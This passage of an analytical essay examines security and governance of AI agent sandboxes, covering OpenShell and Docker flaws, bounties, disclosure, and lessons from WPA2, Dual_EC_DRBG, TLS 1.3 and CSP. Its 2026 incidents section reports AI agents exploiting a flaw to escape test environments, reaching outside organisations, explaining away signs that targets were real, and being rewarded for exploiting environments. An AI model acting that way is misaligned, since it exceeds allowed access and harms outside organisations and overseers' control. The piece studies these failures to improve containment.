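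Trend Micro considers this a limit of OpenShell's scope, not a design flaw, but points out that nothing else in NVIDIA's package for businesses fills the gap. It also finds no protection against an attacker who plants false information in an agent's long-term memory, and no proof that the model running in a sandbox is the one the company approved. Trend Micro sells security products, so it may benefit from advising customers to add another layer of checks. But Microsoft and others have since written specifications for such a layer, so the gap seems real.

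The critique did not look for coding errors. By the end of August, public records listed six flaws in NVIDIA's OpenShell, two critical, two high and two medium. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team, rates one 9.9 out of 10 for severity and warns that an attacker could escape the sandbox and gain higher privileges. In March, NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* had promised "no path to privilege escalation". The day after the escape flaw became public, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) told organisations to apply any necessary updates.

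It isn't clear who found the six flaws in OpenShell. At the end of August, NVIDIA's list of acknowledgements credited outsiders with finding three flaws in NemoClaw, which combines OpenShell with the popular open source agent OpenClaw, but the list included none of the six. NVIDIA may have found those itself, or the people who reported them may have preferred not to be named.

Researchers at Oasis Security found one of the NemoClaw flaws and showed that an attacker could alter the model an agent relied on without touching the sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed it on 25 August. But NVIDIA listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so administrators had to check exactly which code they were running. Underhill's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (2026) reports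 that another security company, Lasso, found that sandboxing might not be enough to stop data theft from NemoClaw and OpenShell.

Docker's runtime has had flaws too. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* counted twelve by mid-November, with an average severity of 6.6, including one in a library that the runtime shares with other software. Docker found at least one of them itself, according to *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), an entry in the CVE Program's main public catalogue of security flaws. A company that searches harder will usually find more flaws, so Docker's twelve against OpenShell's six don't show that its product is less safe.

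Outsiders have a harder job with Docker's runtime because its code is closed, which in Varian's terms raises the cost of effort for everyone except the vendor. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* describes how the company worked out the interface that creates Docker's virtual machines. Rivet wanted to build a product on it, but a security reviewer might have to do similar work before starting a review.

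Most of these outside reviewers sell security products or services, so they gain publicity from finding a flaw even if they don't use the software. They also examine code governed by neutral bodies. In January 2024 Docker announced fixes for four flaws that the security company Snyk had found in container software. One was in runC, the program Docker had donated to the Open Container Initiative. Publicity therefore motivates some of the review that users won't fund, but it draws reviewers towards well-known products and dramatic flaws. A flaw in a small OpenSandbox component would attract much less attention than an escape from an NVIDIA sandbox.

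### Bounties, audits and disclosure rules

A bug bounty pays researchers for each valid flaw they report, so a company can pay for outside testing without commissioning a full audit. In late November, NVIDIA's public bounty paid up to $15,000 but covered only two older products, the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit. Researchers could report OpenShell flaws through an unpaid programme that NVIDIA says covers everything it owns. NVIDIA may also pay for OpenShell reports through private programmes, since *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) describes plans for them.

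Docker has a private bug bounty, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits it to a first reply within two business days. Vercel, a cloud company, has gone further by offering a public bounty for flaws in its sandbox's isolation, according to SecurityBrief UK.

| Programme | Does it cover an agent sandbox? | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's public bounty | No | $15,000 |
| NVIDIA's general disclosure programme | Yes, OpenShell | None |
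| Docker's private bounty | Docker doesn't say publicly | Not public |
| Vercel's public bounty | Yes, Vercel Sandbox | $50,000 a report, $1 million in total |

Vercel, the dominant vendor in the audit example, pays its top reward for a flaw that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It runs the sandboxes itself, so it would bear much of the loss from such a failure.

Neither NVIDIA nor Docker appears to have published an independent code audit of its agent runtime by early December. NVIDIA does not share the results of its internal security tests, so customers can't tell how thoroughly it has examined OpenShell. A customer who wants that information has to ask for it in a contract.

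### Reasons to keep a flaw quiet

A vendor that finds a serious flaw has good reason to stay quiet for a while, because attackers read security notices too. It may also stay quiet to protect sales, and outsiders often can't tell which motive it has. A fixed deadline for publishing the flaw helps, because it gives the vendor time to write a fix but doesn't let it delay disclosure indefinitely.

Docker normally sets a 90-day embargo on publishing the details of a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) lists a flaw that a researcher reported on 25 February and whose details became public 148 days later, on 23 July. That flaw was in a different Docker sandbox, which runs AI models on a Mac, and Docker may have released the fix well before July.

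NVIDIA's programme gives the company more control. Researchers who use it agree not to publish their findings without written permission, whereas under its general policy NVIDIA welcomes public discussion once a fix is out. Under the programme, NVIDIA also doesn't assign CVE numbers, the catalogue entries that many companies use to track flaws, to early releases not meant for production. NVIDIA could have used that exception to keep OpenShell's flaws out of the catalogue, since the software was still new, but it published all six.

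Even a published flaw can be easy to miss. Docker recorded two flaws in Docker Sandboxes in the CVE catalogue in June, but neither was on Docker's security announcements page in mid-August. That page mostly covers Docker Desktop, so this may be an oversight, but a customer who relied on the page would not have known to update.

Consortium members might agree to a long embargo on disclosing a flaw that affects several of their products. When a flaw affects only one vendor, its rivals would want customers to know. But if four members sell runtimes that contain the same flawed component, all four would lose sales if it were disclosed. Under an embargo, customers outside the consortium would be the last to learn of the flaw. No such case is publicly known among agent sandboxes. An unaffected member would still have a reason to object, and an independent researcher could set a disclosure deadline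 that the members couldn't change.

The CNCF's ownership of OpenShell lets the project's maintainers write their own disclosure rules. If they set a fixed deadline and include people from several employers in the group that receives reports, no single company could suppress a report.

### Cheaper searches with AI

AI has already made it much cheaper to search for flaws. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers fixed twelve flaws, all found by AISLE, a start-up that searches code with AI. Some had been in the code for more than twenty years and had gone unnoticed despite the extra money and attention that followed Heartbleed. In its acknowledgements, NVIDIA also credits an automated engine from the Chinese company Tencent that searches for flaws, along with the researchers who worked with it.

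In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. The search took about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

At that price, any one of the 50 firms in the audit example could spend $20,000 to gain $100,000, so it would no longer need a fund or a generous vendor. Each firm would still prefer that someone else paid, but five firms would no longer have to agree.

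After the search, an audit still requires somebody to confirm each finding, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything. When Anthropic published its results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws its model had found. In January Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, ended its bug bounty because poor reports, many written with AI, were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. The free-rider problem has therefore partly moved from finding flaws to fixing them, and a foundation might now do more good by paying maintainers than by paying for another search.

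Attackers can use the same AI tools as defenders. In Varian's model, the result depends on how each side's costs compare with what it stands to gain. If AI cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion, neither gains an advantage, as long as the defenders use it. A vendor with a security team can start immediately, while a lone maintainer may need someone else to pay for the search and help with the results.

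## Whether neutral standards make agents safer

Supporters of foundations sometimes claim more than easier audits or lower switching costs. They argue that neutral governance makes agents safer, on three premises:

1. Companies adopt a standard more widely when no competitor controls it.
2. Wider adoption brings more scrutiny and better tools.
3. More scrutiny and better tools lead to fewer failures of containment, or smaller ones.

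gVisor's history gives some support to the link between neutrality and adoption, although the Model Context Protocol spread quickly while Anthropic still owned it. The link between adoption and scrutiny is weaker, because every new user can leave the auditing to somebody else. Even heavy scrutiny may not prevent failures. Reviewers can study a standard for years and miss a flaw in its design, customers can write careless policies in a sound format, and agents can escape for reasons that no permission format covers. Older parts of computer security offer some evidence on how often this happens.

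### WPA2

The WPA2 protocol has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. The IEEE, an engineers' association with a formal standards process, completed the design in 2004, and the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry consortium, certified products that followed it. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium disclosed a flaw in the design itself.

When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. After the third message, it installs the key and starts a counter whose values must never repeat under that key. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard let the access point resend the third message. A device that received it twice reinstalled the key and reset the counter. An attacker within range could cause this reset and then decrypt some of the traffic.

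Academics had examined this exchange, and one group proved it secure in 2005. Their proof was correct, but it covered whether the key stayed secret, not when a device installed it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, partly blamed the IEEE for working behind closed doors and making its documents hard to obtain, practices that can leave even a widely adopted standard with few independent readers.

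Conforming to WPA2 also did not guarantee security. Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows largely escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message. Some Linux and Android devices were the most vulnerable because their Wi-Fi software followed a suggestion in the standard to erase the key from memory after installing it. When the software installed the key a second time, it used a key made entirely of zeros.

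The consortium was useful afterwards. Suppliers could fix the flaw without replacing the protocol, and the Wi-Fi Alliance added a test for the flaw to its certification. Neither helped owners of devices that no longer received updates.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and TLS 1.3

Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anybody who can predict a random number generator can read what it protects. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it holds a secret number $s_i$ and computes

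$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

Here x takes a point's horizontal coordinate, $r_i$ is the output with its first 16 bits removed, and $s_{i+1}$ is the next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d for which $P = dQ$. Then

$$s_i P = d(s_i Q)$$

That person could recover $s_i Q$ from the output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing bits, then multiply it by $d$ to predict all of the generator's later output.

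Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this publicly in 2007. They couldn't show that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the generator. NIST didn't advise against using it until September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion, and formally withdrew it in 2015. Outsiders had found the problem within about a year but had no power to make NIST act.

The International Organization for Standardization, a more neutral body, had approved the same generator. Certification made matters worse, because a supplier that wanted US government validation had to use the published points. OpenSSL's version of the generator also passed the validation tests, although an ordinary bug, discovered later, stopped it from working at all in normal use.

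TLS 1.3, the current protocol for encrypted web connections, is the strongest example in favour of open standards. The IETF developed it through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. Its working group published every draft free of charge, encouraged academics to analyse the drafts and waited for the results. A team led by Cas Cremers, then at Oxford, built a mathematical model of one draft that included a proposed way for users to log in partway through a connection. The team found that an attacker could impersonate a user, and the working group changed the design before any product depended on it.

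Some of the delay that companies complain about in the IETF therefore improved safety. But the working group had chosen to wait for analysis, which the IEEE, though also formally neutral, had not done for WPA2. A foundation that wanted the same benefit for an agent permission format would have to publish drafts early and hold back version 1.0 until somebody had analysed them.

Neutral bodies can also disagree about what is safe. Some banks asked the IETF to keep an older method that let them decrypt their own traffic for monitoring. The working group refused, and in 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of the IETF's protocol that allowed this decryption.

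### Browser sandboxes

Browser makers greatly improved containment even though the neutral standards for web pages didn't require it. Microsoft restricted what Internet Explorer could change on a computer in 2006, and Google launched Chrome in 2008 with web pages running in sandboxed processes. Chrome began giving each website its own process by default in 2018, after researchers found processor flaws that could leak data between sites. Firefox did the same in 2021.

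NVIDIA compares its agent platform to the browser, and the history of browsers does support letting companies lead on the runtime. But browser makers competed on security partly because open standards for web pages let users switch to a safer browser and still visit the same websites. Those standards did this without specifying how the browser's sandbox should work. A common permission format might likewise lead agent runtime makers to compete on security, by letting customers leave the less secure runtimes.

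### Content Security Policy in use

The web also has a shared permission language, so it is possible to check how well people use one. Content Security Policy (CSP), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets a website list the sources from which its pages may load scripts and other content, and the browser blocks the rest. CSP is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a malicious script into somebody else's page. The format resembles an agent's network policy, with the browser enforcing it.

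*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured whether real policies worked. The researchers, all at Google, used its search index, which held about 106 billion addresses on a billion hostnames, visited within roughly the previous 20 days. About 3.7% of the addresses had a policy, but only 0.16% of the hostnames did, and a million of those hostnames belonged to five shopping platforms. The researchers therefore put the policies into a standard form and counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

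They then looked for four weaknesses:

- The policy allowed scripts written directly into the page, without a one-time code to show which were legitimate.
- It restricted scripts but not plug-ins, such as Flash, that could also run them.
- It allowed content from any website.
- It trusted a website that hosted something an attacker could use to run a script.

| Policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
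|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to limit scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those without obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The first row includes policies that only recorded violations or had another purpose, so the second is a fairer measure. Of the policies in the second row, 87.63% allowed scripts written directly into the page. Many website owners would have had to rewrite large parts of their code to avoid this, so they turned off most of the protection to keep their sites working.

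The third row is more worrying for anyone designing a permission format. These policies avoided the obvious mistakes, yet automatic checks still found ways to bypass half of them, mostly through websites the policies trusted. Of the 15 websites that policies most often trusted for scripts, 14 hosted something unsafe. Policies with long lists of trusted hosts were especially easy to bypass. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length.

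A simple model shows why length matters. If each trusted host has the same independent chance q of being unsafe, a policy with n hosts is safe with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

For 94.8% of 12-host policies to fail, each host would need about a 22% chance of making its policy fail, assuming the hosts are independent. This estimate is rough because real policies share many of the same popular hosts, but it suggests that adding even one more site to a policy carries a considerable risk.

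CSP was managed by a neutral standards body and had several independent implementations and much expert attention, yet most of its policies gave no protection against the attack they were meant to stop. This is strong evidence that a good shared format doesn't necessarily produce good policies. It doesn't show that neutral governance caused the problem, because Weichselbaum and colleagues had no comparable company-owned language to measure. They also counted policies that an attacker could bypass, not successful attacks, and a website with a useless policy may have had other defences. Their figures are also ten years old.

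Scrutiny led to a repair. Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that websites mark each legitimate script with an unguessable one-time code instead of listing trusted hosts. They added a keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that let a marked script load others, so developers had less to rewrite. Janc, a co-author of the study, discussed the work on the W3C's web security mailing list. Google could measure the problem with its search index and try the solution in its browser, and the W3C gave it a way to offer the solution to competitors.

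Agent policies that list trusted websites have a similar weakness. A coding agent usually needs a package registry and a code-hosting service, and strangers can publish on both. A conformance suite can check that a runtime blocks every unlisted website, but the listed ones may still host harmful content.

### Why agents got out in 2026

In 2026, during security tests, agents from several companies left their sandboxes and reached other organisations' systems. The companies' reports let us ask whether better standards would have helped.

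The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's test environment blocked the internet but let agents install software packages through an internal program. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out of the test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

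The program was a shared component with network access, and every agent could reach it. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls this a classic failure of isolation in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* and contrasts it with modern browsers. Browser designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they plan how to limit the damage.

People also missed chances to intervene. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the breach, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Another team had noticed related behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the intended tools didn't work, a problem that no sandbox standard would have prevented.

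A second group of cases came from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI labs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence. It also blames the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

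| Case | Incompatible formats | Over-broad permissions | Missing or failed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Not reported | Partly, since every agent could reach the shared program | Yes, a flaw in that program and alerts that didn't stop the test |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests | Not reported, but the two companies misunderstood the setup | Yes, by mistake | Yes, no adequate check of the network and too little monitoring |
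| A Claude model tested by the UK AI Security Institute | Not reported | Yes, because the testers deliberately gave it internet access | The testers had deliberately turned off its cyber safeguards |

None of these reports lists incompatible policy formats as a cause. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular comes closest to that kind of problem. The companies would probably have caught the mistake if they had shared one machine-readable policy banning internet access and used software to test the connection before each run. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* commits the company to a clearer process for recording how each test works.

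A company-owned format could have done this job just as well if both companies had used it. Neutrality would have mattered only if one had refused to adopt a format that a competitor controlled. These tests were also unusual because companies asked highly capable models to attack computers and removed some of the models' normal safeguards. Over-broad permissions may cause a larger share of the problems with ordinary coding agents, whose mistakes rarely lead to a public report.

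### Whether NVIDIA's platform would have stopped the breach

NVIDIA attributes the escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and considers the existing controls insufficient. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, told reporters that the Open Agent Safety Platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI labs had used it in early evaluations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). NVIDIA sells the platform's hardware and had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

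NVIDIA launched the platform two months after the breach and doesn't appear to have published a test that recreates the breach. The claim therefore rests on the platform's design, which partly supports it.

OpenShell could have limited the package program to download requests, but whether that would have blocked the attack depends on what kind of request triggered the flaw. OpenShell has had a critical escape flaw of its own, and a model that could find an unknown flaw in another product might well have found one in OpenShell.

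There is a better case that Sentry, the layer that runs on separate hardware, would have helped. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents also took control of a machine underneath their test environment. Sentry could have kept monitoring the agents from outside that machine and cut them off. But it protects only servers with the right NVIDIA hardware, and the agents moved through several connected systems.

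An automatic cut-off would also have spared OpenAI's staff the decision they got wrong in June. But it is difficult to use in a security test, because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular found that most monitoring tools flag legitimate test activity as a problem. If false alarms kept ending valid runs, testers might make the cut-off less sensitive or turn it off.

An independent laboratory could test Boitano's claim by rebuilding the environment with simulated companies and running the same model many times, with and without the platform. It should also test a third version in which agents can't reach the shared program. If that inexpensive change stopped nearly as many escapes as the platform did, the breach would be a poor reason to buy special hardware.

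### One shared runtime or several

Irregular's mistake affected several AI labs at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Irregular traces the later disclosures to a single test scenario. If a neutral standard led most companies to adopt the same runtime, a flaw in that runtime could affect many more companies.

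Suppose 1,000 companies use one runtime, and each year there is a 2% chance that attackers find a way out before anybody fixes it. On average that exposes 20 companies a year, but in practice it exposes none in most years and all 1,000 about once in fifty years. Now suppose the companies divide equally among five runtimes. Each gets less review, so its annual risk rises to 5%. The average rises to 50 companies a year, but if the flaws are independent, the chance that all five runtimes fail in the same year is

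$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003$$

or about one in three million.

If each exposed company loses $1 million, the shared runtime costs $20 million in an average year and the five separate ones cost $50 million. With these numbers, separate runtimes are the better choice only if a simultaneous failure does more than $1.5 billion in extra damage, for example because there aren't enough specialists to help every company at once.

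The calculation overstates the benefit of variety because it treats the five runtimes as independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Agent runtimes can fail together for the same reason, and also because they share code. Many depend on the Linux kernel, and a kernel flaw could affect several brands at once.

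Defenders of a single runtime also argue that variety leads to more mistakes. A security team with three policy formats has to remember three sets of defaults, and the CSP study shows how badly people can do with only one. This is a serious argument because much of the trouble in 2026 came from setup errors. But it mainly supports sharing a format and its tests, not all the code underneath.

Encrypted web connections use a shared protocol with several separate implementations. Heartbleed exposed servers that used OpenSSL but not those that used Microsoft's implementation. A common format with several runtimes would also limit the damage from coding errors in agent sandboxes, though not from errors in the format itself. A flaw in WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, affected products from many companies because they had all followed the same specification.

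Conformance tests don't fully solve this, because attackers look for weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model try to break out before an evaluation begins, without internet access and under close human supervision. A standards body could require a similar exercise for certification and repeat it as models improve, since a runtime that passed in 2026 might fail against a 2027 model even if its code hasn't changed.

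### How to measure the effect of governance

None of these cases isolates governance. WPA2 and TLS 1.3 both came from neutral bodies and turned out very differently, while browser sandboxes improved under company control. A better study would follow many projects over time and compare each one before and after its governance changed:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \delta G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

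Y is a measure of safety for project i in quarter t. G equals 1 once no single company can decide the project's direction, and 0 before that. α accounts for lasting differences between projects, γ accounts for changes that affect all projects, such as more capable models, and ε covers everything else. The coefficient δ estimates the effect of neutral governance.

The number of published flaws would be a bad choice for Y, because better scrutiny makes it rise. Containment failures are what matter, but they are rare. Irregular puts its own at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

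$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

runs in each group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. That is more than three times as many as Anthropic reviewed, and repeated runs of one scenario tell researchers less than this formula assumes.

A more practical measure would be the share of forbidden actions that succeed in a fixed set of tests. An independent laboratory could run the same agent against each runtime's default settings every quarter. It could also collect published policies, as Weichselbaum and colleagues did, and count how many prevent what their authors meant to forbid. Docker's Kits would suit this well because each contains its own access requests.

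Companies choose when to give a project away, which could bias the result. They may wait until it is popular, when it would have attracted more reviewers anyway. Joining a foundation can also bring scrutiny unrelated to who votes. The CNCF, for example, requires an outside security audit before a project can reach the foundation's highest level.

Google's staged handover of gVisor could help separate these effects. If the project's test results improve before voting by organisation begins, the cause is more likely to be publicity, audits or new maintainers than the loss of Google's veto. One project can't settle the question, and the laboratory would have to start measuring soon, while Google can still decide alone.
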